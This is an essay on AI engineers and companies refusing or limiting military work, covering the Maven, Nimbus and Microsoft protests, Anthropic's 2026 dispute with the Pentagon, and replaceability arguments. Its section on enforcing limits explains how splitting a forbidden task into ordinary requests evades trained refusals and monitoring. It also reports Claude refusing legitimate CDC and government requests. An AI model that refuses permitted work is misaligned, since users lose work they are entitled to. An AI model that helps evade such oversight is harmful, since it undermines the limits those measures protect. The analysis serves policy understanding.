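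Neither code forbids weapons work. An engineer can follow both while building a missile for a war they think is just, or cite the same clauses to refuse if they think it is unjust. The codes are more useful on testing and honesty. They support Parnas, who resigned because he thought the public was being misled about what the software could do. Programmers in most countries don't need a licence, so expulsion from a professional society would not stop them from working. Membership also does not protect them from dismissal for following the code.

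### Protests over Maven and Nimbus

In 2018, Google employees protesting against Project Maven wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About 4,000 people signed the letter and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google let the contract lapse the following March.

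In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Breese reports that the contract bars the companies from denying service to particular government bodies. Google has said that the work is not aimed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads". Training documents leaked in 2022 showed that Israel's defence ministry could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. This does not prove that the tools were used in an attack, but the contract leaves the companies little room to stop such use if they discover it.

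In October 2021, The Guardian published a letter in which more than 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees anonymously asked their companies to leave Nimbus and cut ties with the Israeli military. In April 2024, Google employees occupied company offices in New York and California for several hours, and police arrested nine of them. Google initially fired 28 people. The organisers said the total reached about 50 and included some who had only been bystanders, while the company said it had dismissed people for disrupting work. In 2025, Amazon fired an engineer who had protested against Nimbus in internal messages.

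### Protests at Microsoft

Microsoft employees formed a group called No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud service. They demanded that Microsoft end its contracts with the Israeli military, disclose all ties to it and protect employees who spoke out. In October 2024, Microsoft fired two employees who had organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In April 2025, two engineers interrupted speeches at the company's 50th anniversary event. Microsoft fired one and ended the employment of the other, who had already given notice.

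Microsoft said in May 2025 that its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used software on their own servers. In August, The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Protesters then occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired four employees over that month's protests. Microsoft later cut off the unit's access to some of its services.

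### Google's classified work in 2026

After open letters from AI workers in February, more than 580 Google employees wrote to Pichai on 27 April 2026, and the number of signers soon passed 600. More than 20 were directors or vice presidents, The Next Web reports, and a third withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Those who signed in 2018 had objected to a single project, but these employees wanted Google to refuse all classified work. They also asked it to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). Their reason resembled Karp and Zamiska's argument for defence work, that special skills bring special duties. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter urging CEO to reject US military* (2026) quotes them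 as writing that their closeness to the technology "creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses.

Google signed the agreement anyway, within days. Liguori, who had signed the letter, stopped working the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she thought Google was going to help kill people. In June, a Google director had already left over the Pentagon contracts, according to Collins (2026) in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the researcher Alex Turner describes lobbying senior colleagues, proposing contract limits that nobody evaluated, and finally leaving.

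Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that he resigned in October because Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little ability to see them (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). Google replied that it reviews all such contracts against its AI principles and has strict policies against retaliation.

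### What refusing costs

Some people who refused defence work lost very little. Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts but kept them. Rotblat had a harder time. Intelligence officers at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the details were invented, but the officers still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. A box with all his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York.

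Liguori had signed an agreement never to criticise Google, and she risked a lawsuit by breaking it. In early November, a Google executive told British staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving.

The consequences of refusing also depend on a person's job. Professors could turn down SDI money and look for other grants, but scientists at government and industrial laboratories had little say over who funded them. Physics Today noted that for some of them, taking the pledge would have amounted to promising to resign. Their colleagues organised a letter to Congress instead. Professors also faced some risk, since a senior Pentagon official told the Senate that he had little interest in funding people who openly rejected the department's aims. Today an engineer on a work visa may lose the right to stay in the country along with the job, while a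 well-known researcher can often find another post within weeks.

Refusers can put pressure on their colleagues too. Jack Ruina, an engineering professor who was himself worried about SDI, objected to the 1980s boycott for this reason. His *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* argues that academics should judge each other's research on its merits and should not press colleagues to choose their work for political reasons. Some opponents of SDI at Cornell wanted to ban the research from campus but gave up the idea. Physics Today reported in 1985 that a university administrator thought they had realised a ban would set a dangerous precedent.

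DeepMind employees in London are seeking the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. On 12 November 2026, two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, for a ballot on recognition. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) puts the number of employees covered at about 1,000, while Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) gives 1,200. If the unions win, they want a contract that lets individuals withdraw from projects such as developing technology that lets armed forces automate killing. An engineer could then refuse one project without resigning, and a colleague who disagreed could still take it on.

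## The case for working only within limits

Some engineers and companies will build for armed forces but forbid certain uses of their work. They may let officers use a model to translate intercepted calls, forecast fuel supplies or search satellite pictures, but not let it attack anyone without human approval. Suppliers write these limits, often called red lines, into their terms. In 2026 Anthropic refused to give up two of its red lines, and the US government tried to shut the company out of federal work.

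People who take this middle position think that a country may need their help to defend itself, but that some uses are wrong or too dangerous whoever orders them. A limit hinders the armed forces less than a refusal does, because they lose only a few uses. But a supplier that sells within limits has to trust its customer to respect them.

### Why these two uses

Anthropic's limits barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the company's reasons. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This is an engineering judgement about a particular model,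 so it could change with a better model.

The case against mass surveillance depends more on the law. Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If an agency bought the phone-location records of a million people from a data broker, an analyst who spent ten minutes on each person would need more than 80 years of full-time work, but many copies of a model could finish in days. Lawmakers had little reason to forbid something that no agency had the staff to do. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

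### How a supplier enforces a limit

A supplier's simplest way to limit how its AI is used is a contract term or usage policy. It works mainly through the customer's own staff, for example when a Pentagon lawyer reviews a planned project and sees that the contract forbids it. If the customer breaks the term, the supplier can sue or stop selling, but only if it finds out.

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This training stays with the model, so it still works on a network that the supplier cannot see. But the model has only the information its users give it. It may refuse to compile files on every protester in a city, yet summarise their travel records if users request them one person at a time. It can also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health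 agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

Monitoring software can check requests as they arrive. On the commercial version of Claude, it can sometimes intervene when it detects harmful activity. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a weaker form that gave each request a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

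A supplier also has some control over where its model runs and which versions it delivers. Lin found that Anthropic had little such control once Claude was on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic handed over a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before anyone could use it. After that, Anthropic could not view requests, change the model or switch it off. It could withhold the next version, but the Pentagon would still have the old one.

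Engineers with security clearances can work beside the users and may notice a forbidden project that software would miss. However, they see only the work they are invited to join, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling their own managers about it.

The table compares these measures in two cases on a classified network. In one, a unit openly plans a forbidden use. In the other, it splits the same work into requests that each look ordinary.

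| Measure | Openly planned use | Use divided into ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer's lawyers may stop it | Works only if someone sees the whole project |
| Trained refusal | The model may refuse | The model will probably comply |
| Monitoring | May flag it, if the customer reads the alerts | May miss it |
| Withholding new versions | Possible if the supplier finds out | Unlikely, as the supplier won't know |
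| Engineers on site | Can object or decline to help | May notice if they work on the project |

None of these measures would reliably stop a customer determined to hide what it was doing. They are more useful with a customer that mostly follows its own rules, because they give its lawyers and officers a reason to say no.

### From contract to ultimatum

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for some time. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic one of its four contracts worth up to $200 million each. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but kept the two limits.

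The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

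Another disagreement concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. As the episode shows, limits are hard to check because a supplier that can't see how the customer uses its model has to ask, and the customer may take the question as interference.

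Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from covered defence systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The two threats conflict, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

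Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this wider ban.

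The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The next morning he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." Lin later found that email hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic as hostile.

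Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because Hegseth had made the designation under two laws. By September the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said its red lines included bans on mass domestic surveillance and on using its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract wording it published allowed all lawful purposes and barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

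That condition matters because Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not require a person to approve each attack. If a weapon passed the directive's reviews, the clause might not stop OpenAI's model from directing it. OpenAI said the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so relaxing the directive later would not change the contract. But the clause would still be no stricter than the 2023 version of the directive.

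After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added in early March that the system would not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. This was closer to what Anthropic had asked for, but people could still argue over whether it covers a search that collects Americans' data by accident, or whether using records an agency bought legally counts as surveillance.

OpenAI relied more on technical controls than on the contract's wording. It said that it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve engineers with security clearances. Running a model in a data centre keeps it off a drone's onboard computer, but does not prevent it from choosing a target and sending the coordinates to a weapon. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was attacking a rival that had just taken over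 his company's business, and he later apologised for the memo's tone. OpenAI's controls could still do more than a contract term alone if its software can block requests and its engineers see enough of the work.

### The workers' letters

Employees of the rival labs had tried to prevent this outcome. In late February, more than 100 Google employees who worked on AI asked their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for limits like Anthropic's. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that urged the two companies to refuse the same uses.

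According to the letter, the Pentagon was playing the labs off against one another. A lab that holds out alone loses the contract to a competitor, so each has a reason to give in first. If all of them refuse the same two uses, the Pentagon has to accept the limits, do without the best models, or compel a company to supply them. The plan needed every major lab to take part, but OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon within days.

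Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She said that AI had an important role in national security, but that OpenAI had announced the agreement before defining its safeguards. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. Unlike the Google employees who opposed all classified work in April, she objected to how the company had set its limits, not to defence work itself.

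Others supported Anthropic in court. In the San Francisco case, 38 people who worked at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief in the Washington case from OpenAI and Google employees, even though OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had taken on its work. It also lists briefs from retired senior officers and 149 former judges.

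### Two laws and two rulings

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court ruled against it by two votes to one. The courts applied different statutes, but that explains only part of the difference.

Lin's case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law that Congress passed when it was worried about attacks on military networks. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this definition covers hidden attacks, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary.

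The D.C. Circuit applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" and includes the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic can pose a risk even if it means well, because it shapes Claude's behaviour through training. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

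Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean deliberate and deceptive acts because it appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage". Otherwise, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems better suited to a law about supply chain attacks. Every AI company shapes its models through training, so the majority's definition could cover all of them and leave an official to decide which ones to exclude.

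The courts also disagreed on matters that the statutes do not explain.

| Issue | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Warning and a chance to reply | Required before the designation | Afterwards was enough |
| Milder measures | No sign that officials considered any | Officials could choose a "clean break" |
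| Outcome | Designation and wider bans struck down | Exclusion from Pentagon systems stands |

The courts disagree partly because they reviewed different actions. Lin also reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, both announced in posts that attacked the company's politics. Those posts are strong evidence of a wish to punish the company. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law, which is easier to explain as a contract dispute.

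They also gave national security different weight. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but found no specific reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model. By then the government had stopped arguing that the company could interfere with Claude during an operation and was relying on the risk of a tampered future version.

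Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems but do not let it bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. They also block Trump's order to other agencies.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

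### Who decides on the use of force

The Pentagon's main argument is that voters choose the president and Congress, who control the armed forces, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports Trump's policies, filed the only brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. One of its fellows said that a company should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

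If a supplier's owner opposed defending Taiwan and forbade the use of the company's model there, many people who like Anthropic's limits would say that a businessman had no right to make that decision. And if four suppliers each set their own limits, an officer whose software combined their models would have to know all four lists.

Limits can also be vague, and someone has to interpret them. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Lin took this as an offer to be flexible, and it was more flexible than an absolute ban. But an officer facing a missile attack at night could hardly wait for the company to respond.

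The D.C. Circuit's majority also worried about software failing in action, warning of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Suppose staff send a model 50,000 requests a day during a campaign and it wrongly refuses one in 2,000. They would get 25 wrongful refusals a day without knowing which requests would fail. Most would waste a minute, but one might delay a warning to troops under fire.

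This is a good reason to test a model's refusals thoroughly, but a weaker reason to object to a contract term, since the term does not make software stop. Anthropic's signature would not have removed the refusals either. The government told Lin that the company might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract, so by its own account the danger would have remained. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", which is also true of OpenAI's and Google's models.

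The democratic argument is stronger, but it doesn't justify everything the government did. It justifies the Pentagon in choosing a supplier that sets no limits, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. It also justifies settling the terms before the armed forces come to depend on a model, because replacing one takes time. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Claude. But the argument does not show that a company must sell on the government's terms, or that officials may punish one that declines. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Elected officials would then have set the limits, which would apply to every supplier.

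### What the limits allow

Critics on the other side think Anthropic's limits forbid too little. In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about the American strike on the school in Minab. He said Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played a part, but that if it had, that use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

His answer follows from how Anthropic drew the limit. It forbids a weapon that attacks without a person's decision, but a model may summarise the intelligence, help rank the targets and suggest a weapon if an officer gives the final approval. The limit sets no minimum review time and no required checks, so an approval after ten seconds would satisfy it.

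The surveillance limit has a similar gap. It protects Americans, while the policy allowed Claude to analyse intelligence on foreigners. A government owes its own citizens particular protections, and it can use domestic surveillance against voters and journalists. But foreigners also have an interest in privacy, and an engineer who objects to mass surveillance because it violates human rights has no obvious reason to object only when the targets are Americans.

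Anthropic could reply that its limits cover the most dangerous uses, and that a longer list would have ended the contract sooner and left it with no influence. Amodei also said that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. This made the limits easier for the Pentagon to accept, but it meant Anthropic could not assure its engineers that their work would stay out of an unjust war or a careless strike.

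The limits therefore suit an engineer who accepts AI-assisted targeting and mainly fears autonomous killing or surveillance at home. An engineer who objects to AI-assisted targeting would need an employer with stricter terms. Either should ask who at the company can see how the customer uses the model, who can grant exceptions, and whether the terms still apply when a contractor such as Palantir builds the model into its own product. If nobody at the company can see this use, the engineer is relying on the Pentagon's lawyers to enforce the limits.

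## Does refusal change what gets built?

Some engineers refuse military work because they don't want to take part in it, whatever anyone else does. Others hope to stop or slow it, and whether they succeed depends on who replaces them. If a replacement starts a month later and does the job equally well, the engineer has given up a salary with almost no effect on the armed force.

### The replaceability argument

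This reasoning is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money. The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, defines a person's replaceability by how much a role's impact would change if the next most likely candidate held it. In its example, a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If she hadn't taken the job, another surgeon probably would have, so she saves fewer than 100 extra lives.

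The argument applied to weapons is that an engineer should judge a refusal by what it changes. If they refuse, the employer will hire someone else, who will do much the same work. Refusing therefore changes little, so the engineer has little reason to refuse in order to affect what gets built. Whether this is true depends on the job, because the employer may not hire a replacement, or the replacement may do the work differently.

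The effect of refusing has two parts, the delay in finding a replacement and the difference in quality between the two people:

work lost = delay × engineer's yearly output + remaining time × (engineer's yearly output − replacement's yearly output)

Suppose a company offers an engineer a two-year job improving a drone's target recognition. The engineer would produce 10 units of improvement a year, or 20 in all. If they refuse, the company takes three months to find a replacement, who produces 9 units a year for the remaining 1.75 years, or 15.75 in all. The refusal therefore reduces the total improvement by 4.25 units, or about a fifth. Of that loss, 2.5 units come from the delay and 1.75 from the replacement's lower output.

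These units measure the drone's capability, not how much good it does. If the engineer would have insisted on safety tests that the replacement skips, the army gets the drone slightly later, and it kills more bystanders. An engineer who refuses for fear of careless killing has to consider that possibility.

The replacement usually leaves another job. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls comparing only a worker and their replacement the "Simple Analysis" and criticises it for ignoring the chain of vacancies that follows. Suppose the replacement comes from another weapons maker, which also takes three months to fill the gap and then hires someone who produces 8 units a year. That company loses 3.75 units over the rest of the two years, which raises the total loss to weapons work to 8 units. If the replacement comes from a firm that writes hospital software, hospitals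 bear the further loss instead.

Few engineers could trace such a chain. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had promoted the argument, later warned against relying on it too much. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advises people to ask a potential employer what it would do if it could not hire them.

### Scarce skills and collective refusal

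The result depends heavily on who is available. In the same two-year job:

| Who fills the post | Delay | Replacement's yearly output | Work lost, out of 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A similar engineer | 3 months | 9 | 4.25 |
| A beginner, because few people know the field | 12 months | 5 | 15 |
| A better engineer | 3 months | 12 | None; the project gains 1 |
| Nobody | – | 0 | 20 |

80,000 Hours points out that people who suit a job unusually well are harder to replace. The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is therefore weak for a radar specialist with a security clearance and strong for a recent graduate at a popular company.

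Refusing together can also make skills scarce. Suppose there are 100 such posts and only 60 suitable people outside the company who would take one. Each of the first 60 refusals loses the company 4.25 units, but each of the next 40 leaves a post empty and loses it 20. If everyone refuses, the company loses 1,055 of 2,000 units. An engineer deciding alone cannot tell whether theirs is the tenth refusal or the seventieth, which is a good reason to organise. The employer can respond by raising pay to attract more candidates, or by using AI coding tools so that it needs fewer engineers.

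### Wrongs that someone else would commit

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity, because people are particularly responsible for what they themselves do.

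A hired killer can't defend a murder by saying that the client could have hired someone else. In Kutz's example, the bomber crews over Dresden were likewise accountable for the raid, though it would have gone ahead without any one of them.

In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) uses replaceability to support taking a lucrative job and giving the money to charity. He also considers objections based on harm and integrity when the job is morally controversial. He argues that every moral theory should treat making a difference as one important consideration. That seems right, and it limits Williams's objection. If George could quietly slow the research and save thousands of people, his discomfort would be a poor reason to refuse the job.

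If an engineer refuses only to stop a project, it is a good reply that someone else would do the work. That is still a poor excuse for taking part in a wrong. An engineer who uses Williams's objection must also show that the work is wrong. If building a missile defence system is permissible, the fact that the engineer is easy to replace doesn't make it wrong.

### Google after Maven

Google's exit did not end Project Maven. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that Palantir quickly took over Google's contract, and that Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision company Clarifai were also involved after Google left. There appears to be no public estimate of how long Google's departure delayed the project, so it may still have had a small effect.

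The change of supplier from Google to Palantir may have mattered more for who controls the system. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the armed forces, although public money paid for its development. Google might have wanted similar terms, but its staff would probably have objected to what the system became.

The protest had a clearer effect on Google itself. In June 2018 the company published principles that ruled out building weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It dropped both pledges in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

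Kahn (2026) reports in *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* that Google had been quietly renewing its ties with the defence establishment since 2018. The company won a Pentagon contract in July 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to classified work despite a letter from its employees. The promise secured by the 2018 protest lasted less than seven years. Protests against Project Nimbus, the cloud contract with Israel, secured no such promise, and dozens of people lost their jobs.

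### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft said it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Employees had been protesting for more than a year, but the company acted seven weeks after The Guardian and its partners published evidence that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls. Evidence about a particular use seems to have influenced Microsoft more than the employees' general demand that it withdraw.

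The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands in August, before the cut-off. Intelligence sources told the paper that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft's decision made the unit move its data in a hurry and lose some useful tools, but the unit kept the recordings. Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military.

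### Replacing Claude

The replacement of Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its two limits is a harder test of the argument because the model had no immediate equivalent. Until late February 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. One official conceded that rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, recalled his alarm at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative", according to Fortune (2026).

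When Anthropic was excluded, possible substitutes already had Pentagon contracts. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon had chosen Google, OpenAI and xAI alongside Anthropic. In the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum, xAI became the second company approved for classified settings, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

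Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that installing another model takes minutes, but that people had built other software and habits around Claude. Parts of Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild them. In March, Air Force Times (2026) quoted Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, as saying that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch because they were still using Claude, and one agency's technology chief hoped for a settlement.

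The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's products faster than Saunders expected. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Pentagon said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The process took about seven months, slightly longer than the six that President Trump had allowed. The armed forces kept using Claude during the changeover, including in the Iran war, so they had a model throughout.

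Several suppliers took over the work. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, named xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models with downloadable weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Sankar also said customers' ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so he had an interest in making the switch sound easy. Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports they link to about difficulties in removing Claude are from March.

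Users' opinions are also inconclusive. In March one contractor called Claude the best model and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. The models had changed between March and September, and Michael was not neutral.

The total cost of replacing Claude does not appear to be public. Saunders called it substantial and said the change reduced productivity. Some effects may be hard to see. A former Pentagon official told Scientific American that people might keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

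The dispute also made the next refusal easier for the Pentagon to handle, because several alternatives are already running. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports a surge of interest from officials and investors in small defence companies such as Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI.

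Anthropic's refusal had some influence on the terms. After criticism from staff and the public, OpenAI added wording on domestic surveillance that its initial agreement lacked. A calculation that counts only lost output would leave out this effect. Anthropic might also have kept some influence by staying, but it would have had to accept the contract standard it had rejected.

### What engineers say they would do

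Collective refusal needs enough willing people. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a survey of how 160 American AI professionals felt about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon. About three-quarters were positive or neutral, and respondents were more willing to work on projects with humanitarian uses.

In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked whether respondents supported or opposed other researchers working on particular military uses of AI. In the results, published in 2021, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, while work on logistics software met much less opposition. In a 2022 RAND study of how comfortable software engineers were with different military uses of AI, about a third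 of those at three large Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses.

These results are compatible, because someone can accept Pentagon money for disaster relief and still oppose autonomous weapons. But the surveys all predate ChatGPT and the Pentagon's contracts with frontier labs, so they are weak evidence about engineers in 2026. They also measured opinions, and disapproving of a project is much easier than resigning over it.

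Petitions are more recent but include only people willing to sign. About 4,000 people signed the Maven letter in 2018, equal to nearly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company. About 600 signed a letter opposing classified work in April 2026, equal to less than 1%. Opposition may have fallen, but some opponents may have kept quiet after Google fired people over the Nimbus protests.

### Engineers in China

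Supporters of defence work sometimes say that Chinese engineers cannot refuse, so refusals elsewhere only help China. Open refusal in China is certainly riskier. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the government does not allow independent trade unions. Signing a public letter like the one at Google could end an engineer's career or have worse consequences.

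Chinese engineers' silence about military work is poor evidence that they all consent to it, because speaking out is dangerous. Some do act together when the subject is less dangerous. In 2019 Chinese programmers organised an online protest, 996.ICU, against working from nine to nine, six days a week. An engineer who dislikes weapons can also take a job in computer games or move abroad without giving a reason, and outsiders cannot count these quiet refusals.

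The claim about China also conflicts with the replaceability argument when both are applied to the same job. If other people quickly replace Americans who refuse, the refusals barely slow American weapons development and give China almost no advantage. But if the refusals would seriously weaken the United States, they do change what gets built, and the engineers who refuse must weigh the harm they prevent against the risk of a weaker defence.

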